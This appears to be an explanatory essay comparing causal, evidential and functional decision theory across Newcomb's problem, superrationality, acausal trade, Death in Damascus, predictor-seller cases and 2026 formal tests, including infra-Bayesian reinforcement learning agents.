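Two programs can also match without any shared history. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) writes Newcomb's problem as a short program that uses two others, one that chooses between the boxes and one that makes the prediction. These two always give the same output but need not be alike in any other way. None of the programs takes an input, so each one's code alone determines its output.

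Nesov argues that the choosing program will model its situation incorrectly if it looks only for places where its own code appears, and that it should instead search for proofs of what the whole program would return for each choice, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 forum post, proposes giving such an agent a "Correlator", a module that searches for proofs that two pieces of code are similar enough to give the same output. The module needs both pieces of code, but no information about how they came to be written.

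A common cause cannot explain why independently written programs match. Physics can, but only by explaining each machine's result separately, from that machine's structure and the laws of nature. If your machine had had a different past, the other's choice would not have changed, as with the two species that reached the same decision theory independently. So of the two accounts, only the mathematical one supports cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

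| Case | Shared history | Same function | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program and its copy | Yes | Yes | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Matching programs with separate origins | No | Yes | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A predictor that reads a marker | Yes | No | Both boxes | One box, unless you can work out the forecast | Both boxes |

EDT does not depend on either account, while FDT depends on the mathematical one.

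### Copies that are not quite identical

Carlsmith does not think the argument for cooperating requires perfect copies. The copying might have introduced small errors, or you might have a blue hat and the copy a red one. The copy might even want to make paperclips while you want to build a utopia. Carlsmith would still cooperate if your choices remained closely correlated and cooperation were valuable enough to both of you.

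Some differences between you and your copy are more likely than others to stop your choices from matching. Suppose you see a light that means the copy has already chosen, and the copy saw no such light. The light reveals nothing about which choice the copy made, but some people who saw it would think they might as well defect now. It could therefore spoil the match, while a difference in hat colour would not.

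Let m be the probability that the copy's reasoning matches yours in every way that affects the choice, and suppose that otherwise its choice has nothing to do with yours. With the payoffs in Carlsmith's case, the advantage of cooperating under FDT is:

1,000,000m − 1,000

Cooperating is therefore better whenever m is above 0.001. The same formula gives the advantage of one-boxing if m is the probability that the predictor has worked out your function's output correctly.

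Soares recommends dividing imperfect prediction into cases like this. If a predictor reasons correctly about you 95% of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time, it is right 97.5% of the time. But you can't infer m from a 97.5% record, because a predictor that reads a marker could have the same record with m at zero. Carlsmith doubts that every imperfect predictor is a mixture of a perfect one and something else, and Soares agrees that some are not. A follower of EDT needs to know only the overall correlation, whereas a follower of FDT also needs to know how much of it comes from shared reasoning.

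MacAskill thinks this leads to an implausible jump. He considers a series of physical processes, each slightly more like a predictor than the one before. The first merely happens to be correlated with your choice, and the final one simulates you. Somewhere along the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders of FDT reply that tiny changes often switch the best choice. If the price of a hotel rises a penny at a time, at some point one more penny will make you choose a different hotel.

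The formula behaves this way, since the two choices are equally good at m = 0.001 and almost equally good near that value. However, m measures your uncertainty about whether the other system shares your reasoning. You might know everything about a halfway process and still be unable to say whether it shares your reasoning. The formula would then need degrees of sameness between functions, which FDT does not yet have an agreed way to measure.

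### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill's most basic objection is that physics does not settle which function a machine computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and returns its negative. If foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact determines which description is right. There would then be no fact about whether a predictor has run your algorithm, even if it simulated you.

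One reply is that FDT requires only that you can infer one function's output from the other's, so the functions don't have to be identical. If your simulation prints "deux boîtes" when you say "two boxes", you can translate its output and see what your choice implies for the prediction. The simulation may also use more electricity and run at a different speed, but these differences matter only if the payoffs depend on them. Similarly, if you learn that the ordinary calculator shows 5, you can infer that the foreign one shows −5, whichever way you interpret the sign.

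This deals with the calculators, but MacAskill has a harder case. Under a strange enough translation, some process in the US economy might count as running your decision function. Supposing that the function gave a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, and that difference could outweigh the value of the boxes. Demski concedes that this is one of the main obstacles to a good account of when two processes run the same computation. He also thinks others need such an account, including anyone who believes that whether a creature suffers depends on what its brain computes.

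A natural restriction is to count only translations that save you work. A proof that two programs are equivalent lets you work out one program's output from the other's. But if someone could build a translation only by first calculating your answer and then matching it to the economy, you can't use it to avoid that calculation. The restriction would probably exclude the worst cases, though it makes sameness depend partly on what the agent finds hard to calculate. That is a problem if the link is supposed to be an objective mathematical fact, but less of one if, as Demski suggests, we treat these dependences as subjective in the way probabilities are.

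### Superrationality

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that ordinary people with no copies or predictors could use the same kind of reasoning, which he called superrationality. Superrational players assume that they will all find the same answer to a symmetrical problem, so they choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate with each other but defect against an opponent they know will reason in the usual way.

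The best answer can involve chance. *Acausal Trade*, a page on the Less Wrong wiki, describes Hofstadter's game for 20 players who cannot communicate. If exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that player gets it, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If each asks with probability p, the probability that exactly one does is:

20p(1 − p)^19

The chance that somebody wins is highest when p is 1/20. It is then 37.7%, which is worth about $19 million to each player. If they all reasoned that they had nothing to lose by asking, they would all ask and get nothing. The solution requires players who think alike but whose dice fall independently. Twenty perfect copies with identical simulated dice would all do the same thing, so they could never win. Shared reasoning gives the players the same policy, but some physical difference has to make their dice land differently.

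The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness, because when two people add the same numbers, their agreement has no effect on the sum, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is supposed to affect which answer is correct. A causal theorist can accept that two ideal reasoners will make the same choice and still maintain that both will defect. Drescher's argument assumes, against the causal theorist, that what matters is what would be true if you cooperated, even if you don't cause it, so it cannot persuade someone who rejects that assumption.

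In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests another way to get cooperation, by changing what the players care about. Suppose two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences wants the lowest total. If the other prisoner stays silent, the total is two years for silence and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT can then recommend silence without any link between the choices. But this does not solve the problem for selfish players, including the programs in Carlsmith's case.

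Drescher points out that real people are rarely as alike as superrationality requires, and he knew of no satisfactory treatment of partial similarity. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about voting. If you live on an isolated island and the polls have closed everywhere else, you might still vote because your vote is evidence that others like you voted too. This makes sense only if you should expect higher turnout when you vote for this reason. The more your decision depends on unusual decision theory, the less evidence it gives about the millions who vote for ordinary reasons.

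### Trade between agents who never meet

Acausal trade extends this reasoning to agents who have different goals and can never communicate. Each does something the other wants because it expects that the other has predicted this and will do something for it in return. The agents might be too far apart for light to travel between them, or in different branches of a quantum universe. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists.

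*Acausal Trade* gives the example of an agent that values time and another that values space. The first might find itself in a universe with plenty of space and little time, and the second in the reverse. Suppose each can produce either one unit of what it values or ten units of what the other values. If both work for themselves, each gets one unit, and if both work for the other, each gets ten. Let e be your credence that the other agent exists, and r the amount by which your helping raises the probability that it helps you, if it exists. Helping is worthwhile when:

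10 × e × r > 1

If e is one half, r must be greater than 0.2. Under CDT, r is zero because your act has no effect on the other agent. Under EDT, r depends on how much evidence your choice gives about the other agent's choice. Under FDT, it depends on whether the other agent computes or correctly predicts your decision function.

The argument needs facts about the universe as well as logic:

| What the argument needs | From physics or cosmology | From logic |
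|---|---|---|
| The other agent exists | A universe large enough to contain it, or other branches | Nothing, unless every mathematical structure is real |
| It reasons similarly | A process, such as evolution, that produces such reasoners | The same function gives the same output for the same input |
| It models you | Enough knowledge and computing power to work out what agents like you do | If it reasons correctly about your procedure, it gets the right answer |

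The last requirement is difficult to meet because no information about you can reach the other agent, which has to work out from general principles what kinds of agents exist and how they decide. The lack of contact also limits what you can trade over. If a perfect copy of you leaves on a spaceship, your choices will match as long as you both receive the same information. If you then hear local news, you cannot expect the copy to act on it. Two distant agents can coordinate only through reasoning that does not depend on anything just one of them knows.

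A partner that predicts you well enough to trade with you would also predict whether you would back out at the last moment to keep your resources. The partners must also be able to offer each other something worthwhile, and each must care about what happens in a place it will never see. This last condition is plausible, since many people care about distant strangers. Estimating e and r is much harder. Agents with many different goals might exist, and a favour for one could harm another, so you would have to weigh possible partners by how likely each is to exist and to return the favour.

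## Whether earning more against predictors shows a theory is right

We might choose between EDT, CDT and FDT by comparing how much money their followers make. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The taunt is short for an argument:

1. One-boxers foreseeably leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers.
2. Everyone in the problem wants only money.
3. If a theory's advice foreseeably leaves people worse off than people who decide in some other way, the theory is wrong.
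4. CDT recommends two-boxing, so CDT is wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the description of the problem, so the dispute is about premise 3. Topper (2020) accepts something close to it in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Since every decision theory is an attempt to maximise expected utility, Topper thinks we should use whichever does so most effectively. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

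Premise 3 is too strong as stated. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that every theory earns less than some rival in a problem that pays people just for using the rival. Newcomb's problem is fairer because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, not to the reasoning behind it. One-boxers can therefore limit premise 3 to problems with this feature.

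Two-boxers reject the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers earn more. James Joyce replies that it compares people who had different options. The typical one-boxer faced a full box and could have had $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. The typical two-boxer could have had nothing or $1,000, and took the $1,000. Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Two-boxers can also taunt one-boxers with "why ain't you richer?", as Bourne and Caddick Bourne phrase it, since every one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

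Lewis did not think his reply should convince a one-boxer. Newcomb's predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally by CDT's standard, and Lewis proved that no predictor could do the same by EDT's standard. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice were one-boxing, taking one box would be a nearly certain sign of the million, so EDT would recommend it, which is a contradiction. The same goes for two-boxing. If EDT rated the choices equally, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave the million. Two-boxing would then be better by $1,000, which contradicts the equal rating.

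EDT can therefore lose this contest only if the results differ from what we should expect. Lewis concluded that "it's a standoff", since one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor can openly reward irrationality. But the proof also shows that the contest favours EDT because EDT ranks each choice by how well off you should expect someone who makes it to be, and the taunt compares people in the same way.

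In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a different link between rationality and money. A two-boxer in his dialogue comes to think that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they have. One-boxers have more, but a two-boxer could say that one-boxers did nothing to create the million.

### Newcomb University

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, tests these comparisons with a short play. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and getting shocked. He explains to a visitor, Ms. Neutra, that each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it:

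| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Don't touch | Worse shock | Nothing |

Touching an outlet is better whatever it predicted. But the outlets predict so accurately that nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. Only experts in avoiding shocks get shocked, because they touch the outlets, while first-year students walk past unharmed.

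A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT and wants to minimise the number of shocks other people receive. She takes out a stun gun. A device on the ceiling predicted last week whether she would shock Neutra today, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not:

| | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock her today | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
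| Don't shock her | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Neutra remembers what happened last week and offers to tell Evidentia, who covers her ears because either answer would persuade her that a shock today was pointless, and the device would have foreseen that and given Neutra the twenty shocks. It later turns out that the device scanned Neutra by mistake, and that Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that a kind and rational person would do it, but she remembers her own week, so she hopes that Neutra won't.

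Neutra thinks both professors are mad. Elga argues that their problems have the same structure, so almost no decision theorist can agree with Neutra. If you should leave the outlets alone because people who do so avoid shocks, you should also fire the stun gun, because the people Evidentia shocks receive one shock instead of twenty. Yet comparing results seems decisive when applied to the outlets and cruel when applied to the stun gun.

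Elga suspects that details of the stories mislead us, and he does not conclude that both theories are wrong. For example, a reader may half believe that the outlets are ordinary, and CDT also says to leave ordinary outlets alone. Elga thinks a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposite answer is tempting. A one-boxer who relies on the taunt therefore has to explain why it loses its appeal when Evidentia raises the stun gun.

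### Meeting Death in Damascus

Some predictors try to harm you whatever you choose. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced, Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted which city you will be in and must go there. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death is a perfect predictor and you value your life at $1,000. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

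CDT gives unstable advice here. If you are 90% sure that you will stay, you are also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as you lean towards fleeing, you become surer that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better. Joyce thinks you should keep adjusting until neither option looks better. This happens when your credence that you will stay is 0.5005 and both options are worth $499.50. You may then do either. You die either way, but EDT and FDT recommend staying, which saves the $1 that fleeing costs.

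Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a way to escape. Travel is now free, and a merchant offers to choose your city with a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. Suppose the coin costs $1, and let q be your credence that Death will be in Damascus. CDT gives:

U(Damascus) = 1,000(1 − q)

U(Aleppo) = 1,000q

U(coin) = 500 − 1 = 499

The values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, although you are certain to die without it and have an even chance of living with it. EDT values the coin at $499 and each city at nothing, so it recommends the coin. FDT does too. Levinstein and Soares reason that Death runs your decision procedure, so he would be in Aleppo if it returned "Aleppo", but he cannot learn from it how the coin will land.

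Joyce's reply to the taunt does not work here. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem had better options, but in this case everyone has the same ones: a city where Death is waiting, a city where he is not, and a coin that picks between them. People who buy the coin live longer on average, even though the predictor gives them no advantage.

*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) defends CDT by asking how Death could predict so well. A person evenly divided between the cities might pick one at random in their head, and would then have no reason to pay for a coin. Levinstein and Soares block this by assuming Death can predict a mental coin toss too. Lu doubts that anything could explain such an ability. Records of your past behaviour would not help much, because you have never been in this situation. If Death simulated your reasoning, the simulation would get no further than the point where you are evenly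 divided.

But a choice that seems random to the person making it may still be predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a deterministic computer program whose code the predictor has. The predictor can run whatever rule the program uses to break ties, such as choosing the first option in alphabetical order. Lu's objection succeeds only if the tie-break is truly random.

A blog post by Schwarz, also called *Dicing with death*, shows how much depends on this. It counts survival as 10 and death as 0, and writes d for the price of the coin:

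| What Death can predict | Average result under CDT | Average result under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0, if you choose a city |
| Only the tie-break | Apparently 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | Apparently 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the only one of the four where EDT does better. Schwarz also questions whether CDT recommends indecision in that case. If Death can foresee how you will break the tie, being undecided means certain death, and either city looks better than that. Buying the coin is unstable too. Suppose you must give up both arms to get it. Once you are confident that you will buy it, you should think Death doesn't know where you will be, so you could go straight to Aleppo, keep your arms and have a fair chance of living. On this view CDT recommends nothing. Schwarz finds that a little awkward, and grants that deciding to buy the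 coin is the best of the unstable options.

Lu also argues that CDT would be right even if Death had this ability. Suppose you are taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's movements. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. You should clearly use it, and CDT implies this too, because the gadget spoils the information the goalkeeper relies on. Now suppose the goalkeeper instead predicts your kick as you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar you without improving your chance of scoring, and that Ahmed's case is like this one.

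The goalkeeper case is like Ahmed's, which makes it weak support for CDT. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of the penalties that people aim for themselves, and cannot foresee what the gadget will do, players with the gadget score about half the time and the others almost never. Anyone who finds the gadget useless probably doubts that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed could be so good. Lu accepts that causal theorists would fare badly against Death, and attributes this to the bad situation they are in.

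Levinstein and Soares also describe a case that no change to CDT's treatment of ties could fix. You can now pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

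Climbing is worse than going to either city wherever Death is, so CDT rules it out and its followers die with nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. This case is closer to Newcomb's problem than to the coin, because the climbers had better options. With Death on Olympus, either city would have given them $1,000. A committed two-boxer can therefore give the same reply as before.

### A seller who profits from causal theorists

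Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where causal theorists lose money they could simply have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so you should expect to lose:

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

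EDT recommends buying nothing. For CDT, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be your credences that she predicted you would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money if she predicted anything except box 1, which has probability p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. CDT therefore values one of the boxes at no less than:

0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

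So a causal theorist buys a box, and as soon as she has paid she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows she will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 if she does. She cannot commit to buying nothing, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by turning down both offers.

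Causal theorists might deny that anyone could predict them this well, but the seller does not need to be very accurate. With an accuracy of 0.55, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying one of the boxes is then at least five cents, but the seller makes five and a half cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer with an unpredictable coin could choose a box at random and make a profit, but the seller could respond by emptying both boxes whenever she saw someone toss a coin, in which case CDT would advise against tossing one.

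Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you know you will make it. This rules out all three options. If you know you will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if you know you will buy nothing, both boxes probably contain money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but it is a weaker objection to two-boxing. Buying a box does not causally dominate buying nothing, because you lose $1 if the box is empty. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance therefore doesn't have that reason to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a theory that keeps the dominance principle and avoids the loss. Its followers consider several sets of credences, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and one that makes box 2 probably empty, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst.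 They buy nothing from the seller and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Judging a policy instead of an act

Before the predictor has examined you, the theories largely agree, since even CDT favours deciding to take one box at that stage, as Spohn argued. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers, so CDT recommends paying up to that much to be bound to taking one box. After the prediction, CDT recommends taking both boxes. Causal theorists see no inconsistency, because only the earlier commitment affects what goes into the box.

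One could change CDT so that you always follow the policy you would have committed to earlier. This would save the buyer from paying $0.20 on Monday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the advice then depends on when the problem starts. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face the two boxes on Saturday. If the problem begins with the peppermint decision, the best policy on Thursday includes taking one box. Without that decision, your first choice comes after the scan, and you should take both.

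FDT avoids this because it is updateless and evaluates whole policies from the outset. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the difference precise by adding variables to a causal graph that represent the mechanisms behind events, such as the rule that produces an act. It can then define updatelessness by the question one uses the graph to answer.

A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the cost. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects that you would take only that box on seeing it full. You look, and the million is there. CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, since your choice no longer tells you anything about the contents. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. At an accuracy of 0.99, taking both is worth $11,000 as a policy, as in the ordinary problem. If you would leave the $1,000 when the million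 is there and take it when the other box is empty, your policy is worth:

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Before you look, it is obvious which policy is better. Afterwards, following it means giving up money because of a risk that you know did not materialise. The amount can be much larger. If the first box held $900,000, a policy of leaving it would be worth $999,000 and a policy of taking it $910,000, so under FDT you would leave the $900,000 even though you could see it. EDT recommends committing to one box before looking and taking both afterwards, so its earlier and later advice conflict, as CDT's does in the ordinary problem.

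A case from Levinstein and Soares shows that comparing people's wealth cannot settle which kind of judgement is right. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She explains that she sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying does not get rid of termites.

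Suppose the predictor is perfect and one house in a hundred has termites. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Among all homeowners, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Payers do better among recipients only because the predictor writes to them when their houses are sound. Similarly, when the boxes are transparent, people who take both do better among those who see the million, but FDT's followers do better among everyone who plays. The taunt supports FDT only if you count everyone who might have been in the situation, and a critic can ask why someone who already knows which situation they are in should do that.

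### Two formal tests from 2026

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a measure. Imagine that a policy-maker could make a whole population follow a theory, perhaps through education, and ask how well off people would be on average. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Assuming that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the difference in average winnings is:

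CDT's average − EDT's average = x − zΔ

CDT does better when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor uses only facts such as age, sex and education, changing the population's theory does not change the predictor's forecasts, so Δ is zero and everyone earns $1,000 more under CDT. If the predictor also picks up signs of the theory itself, for example from brain activity, Δ could be large. With a Δ of 0.05, EDT's followers earn $49,000 more on average than CDT's.

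Sjölander proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, on which you choose the option with the highest expected utility for you, rather than the highest average for people in general. He proves that it is the best theory by his measure if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their winnings only through what they do. The second condition fails if a predictor detects which theory a person follows. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow personal decision theory take both boxes and earn the same as those who follow CDT.

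The result therefore depends entirely on whether the policy-maker's intervention affects the prediction. A two-boxer can accept all of this, because changing people's theory before the predictor examines them is a kind of commitment, and CDT already favours committing to one box when that affects the prediction. The measure does not determine what someone should do once the box has been filled.

The other test used computer agents. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does not have to put a probability on everything. Where it has no basis for one, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst of them. This approach is called infra-Bayesianism. In their Newcomb test the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held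 $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. The predictor read this policy, not the final act, and with accuracy α it forecast one-boxing with probability:

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected winnings are 10q + (1 − p). These rise with p when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55 and fall when it is below, so the best policy is always to take one box in the first case and always to take both in the second. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently found this policy.

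Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories in this problem, but they only describe what CDT and EDT would recommend and did not run agents that follow either theory. EDT also switches at 0.55, which they partly acknowledge by saying that it takes one box too, but for the wrong reason. They did run ordinary Bayesian agents in a different test, a choice between two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that usually paid better could also cause a catastrophic loss. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent began with a credence of only 0.01 that its world was risky, its median loss compared with the best policy was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 and the Bayesian agent lost 0.4. These results concern caution about mistaken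 beliefs, not success against predictors, since the machines did not predict the agents' choices.

Caution also doesn't seem to explain the Newcomb result, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent takes one box because they told it that the forecast varies with its policy. If the agent held q fixed while comparing policies, as CDT requires once the prediction has been made, 10q + (1 − p) would be highest at p = 0, and the agent would take both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy.
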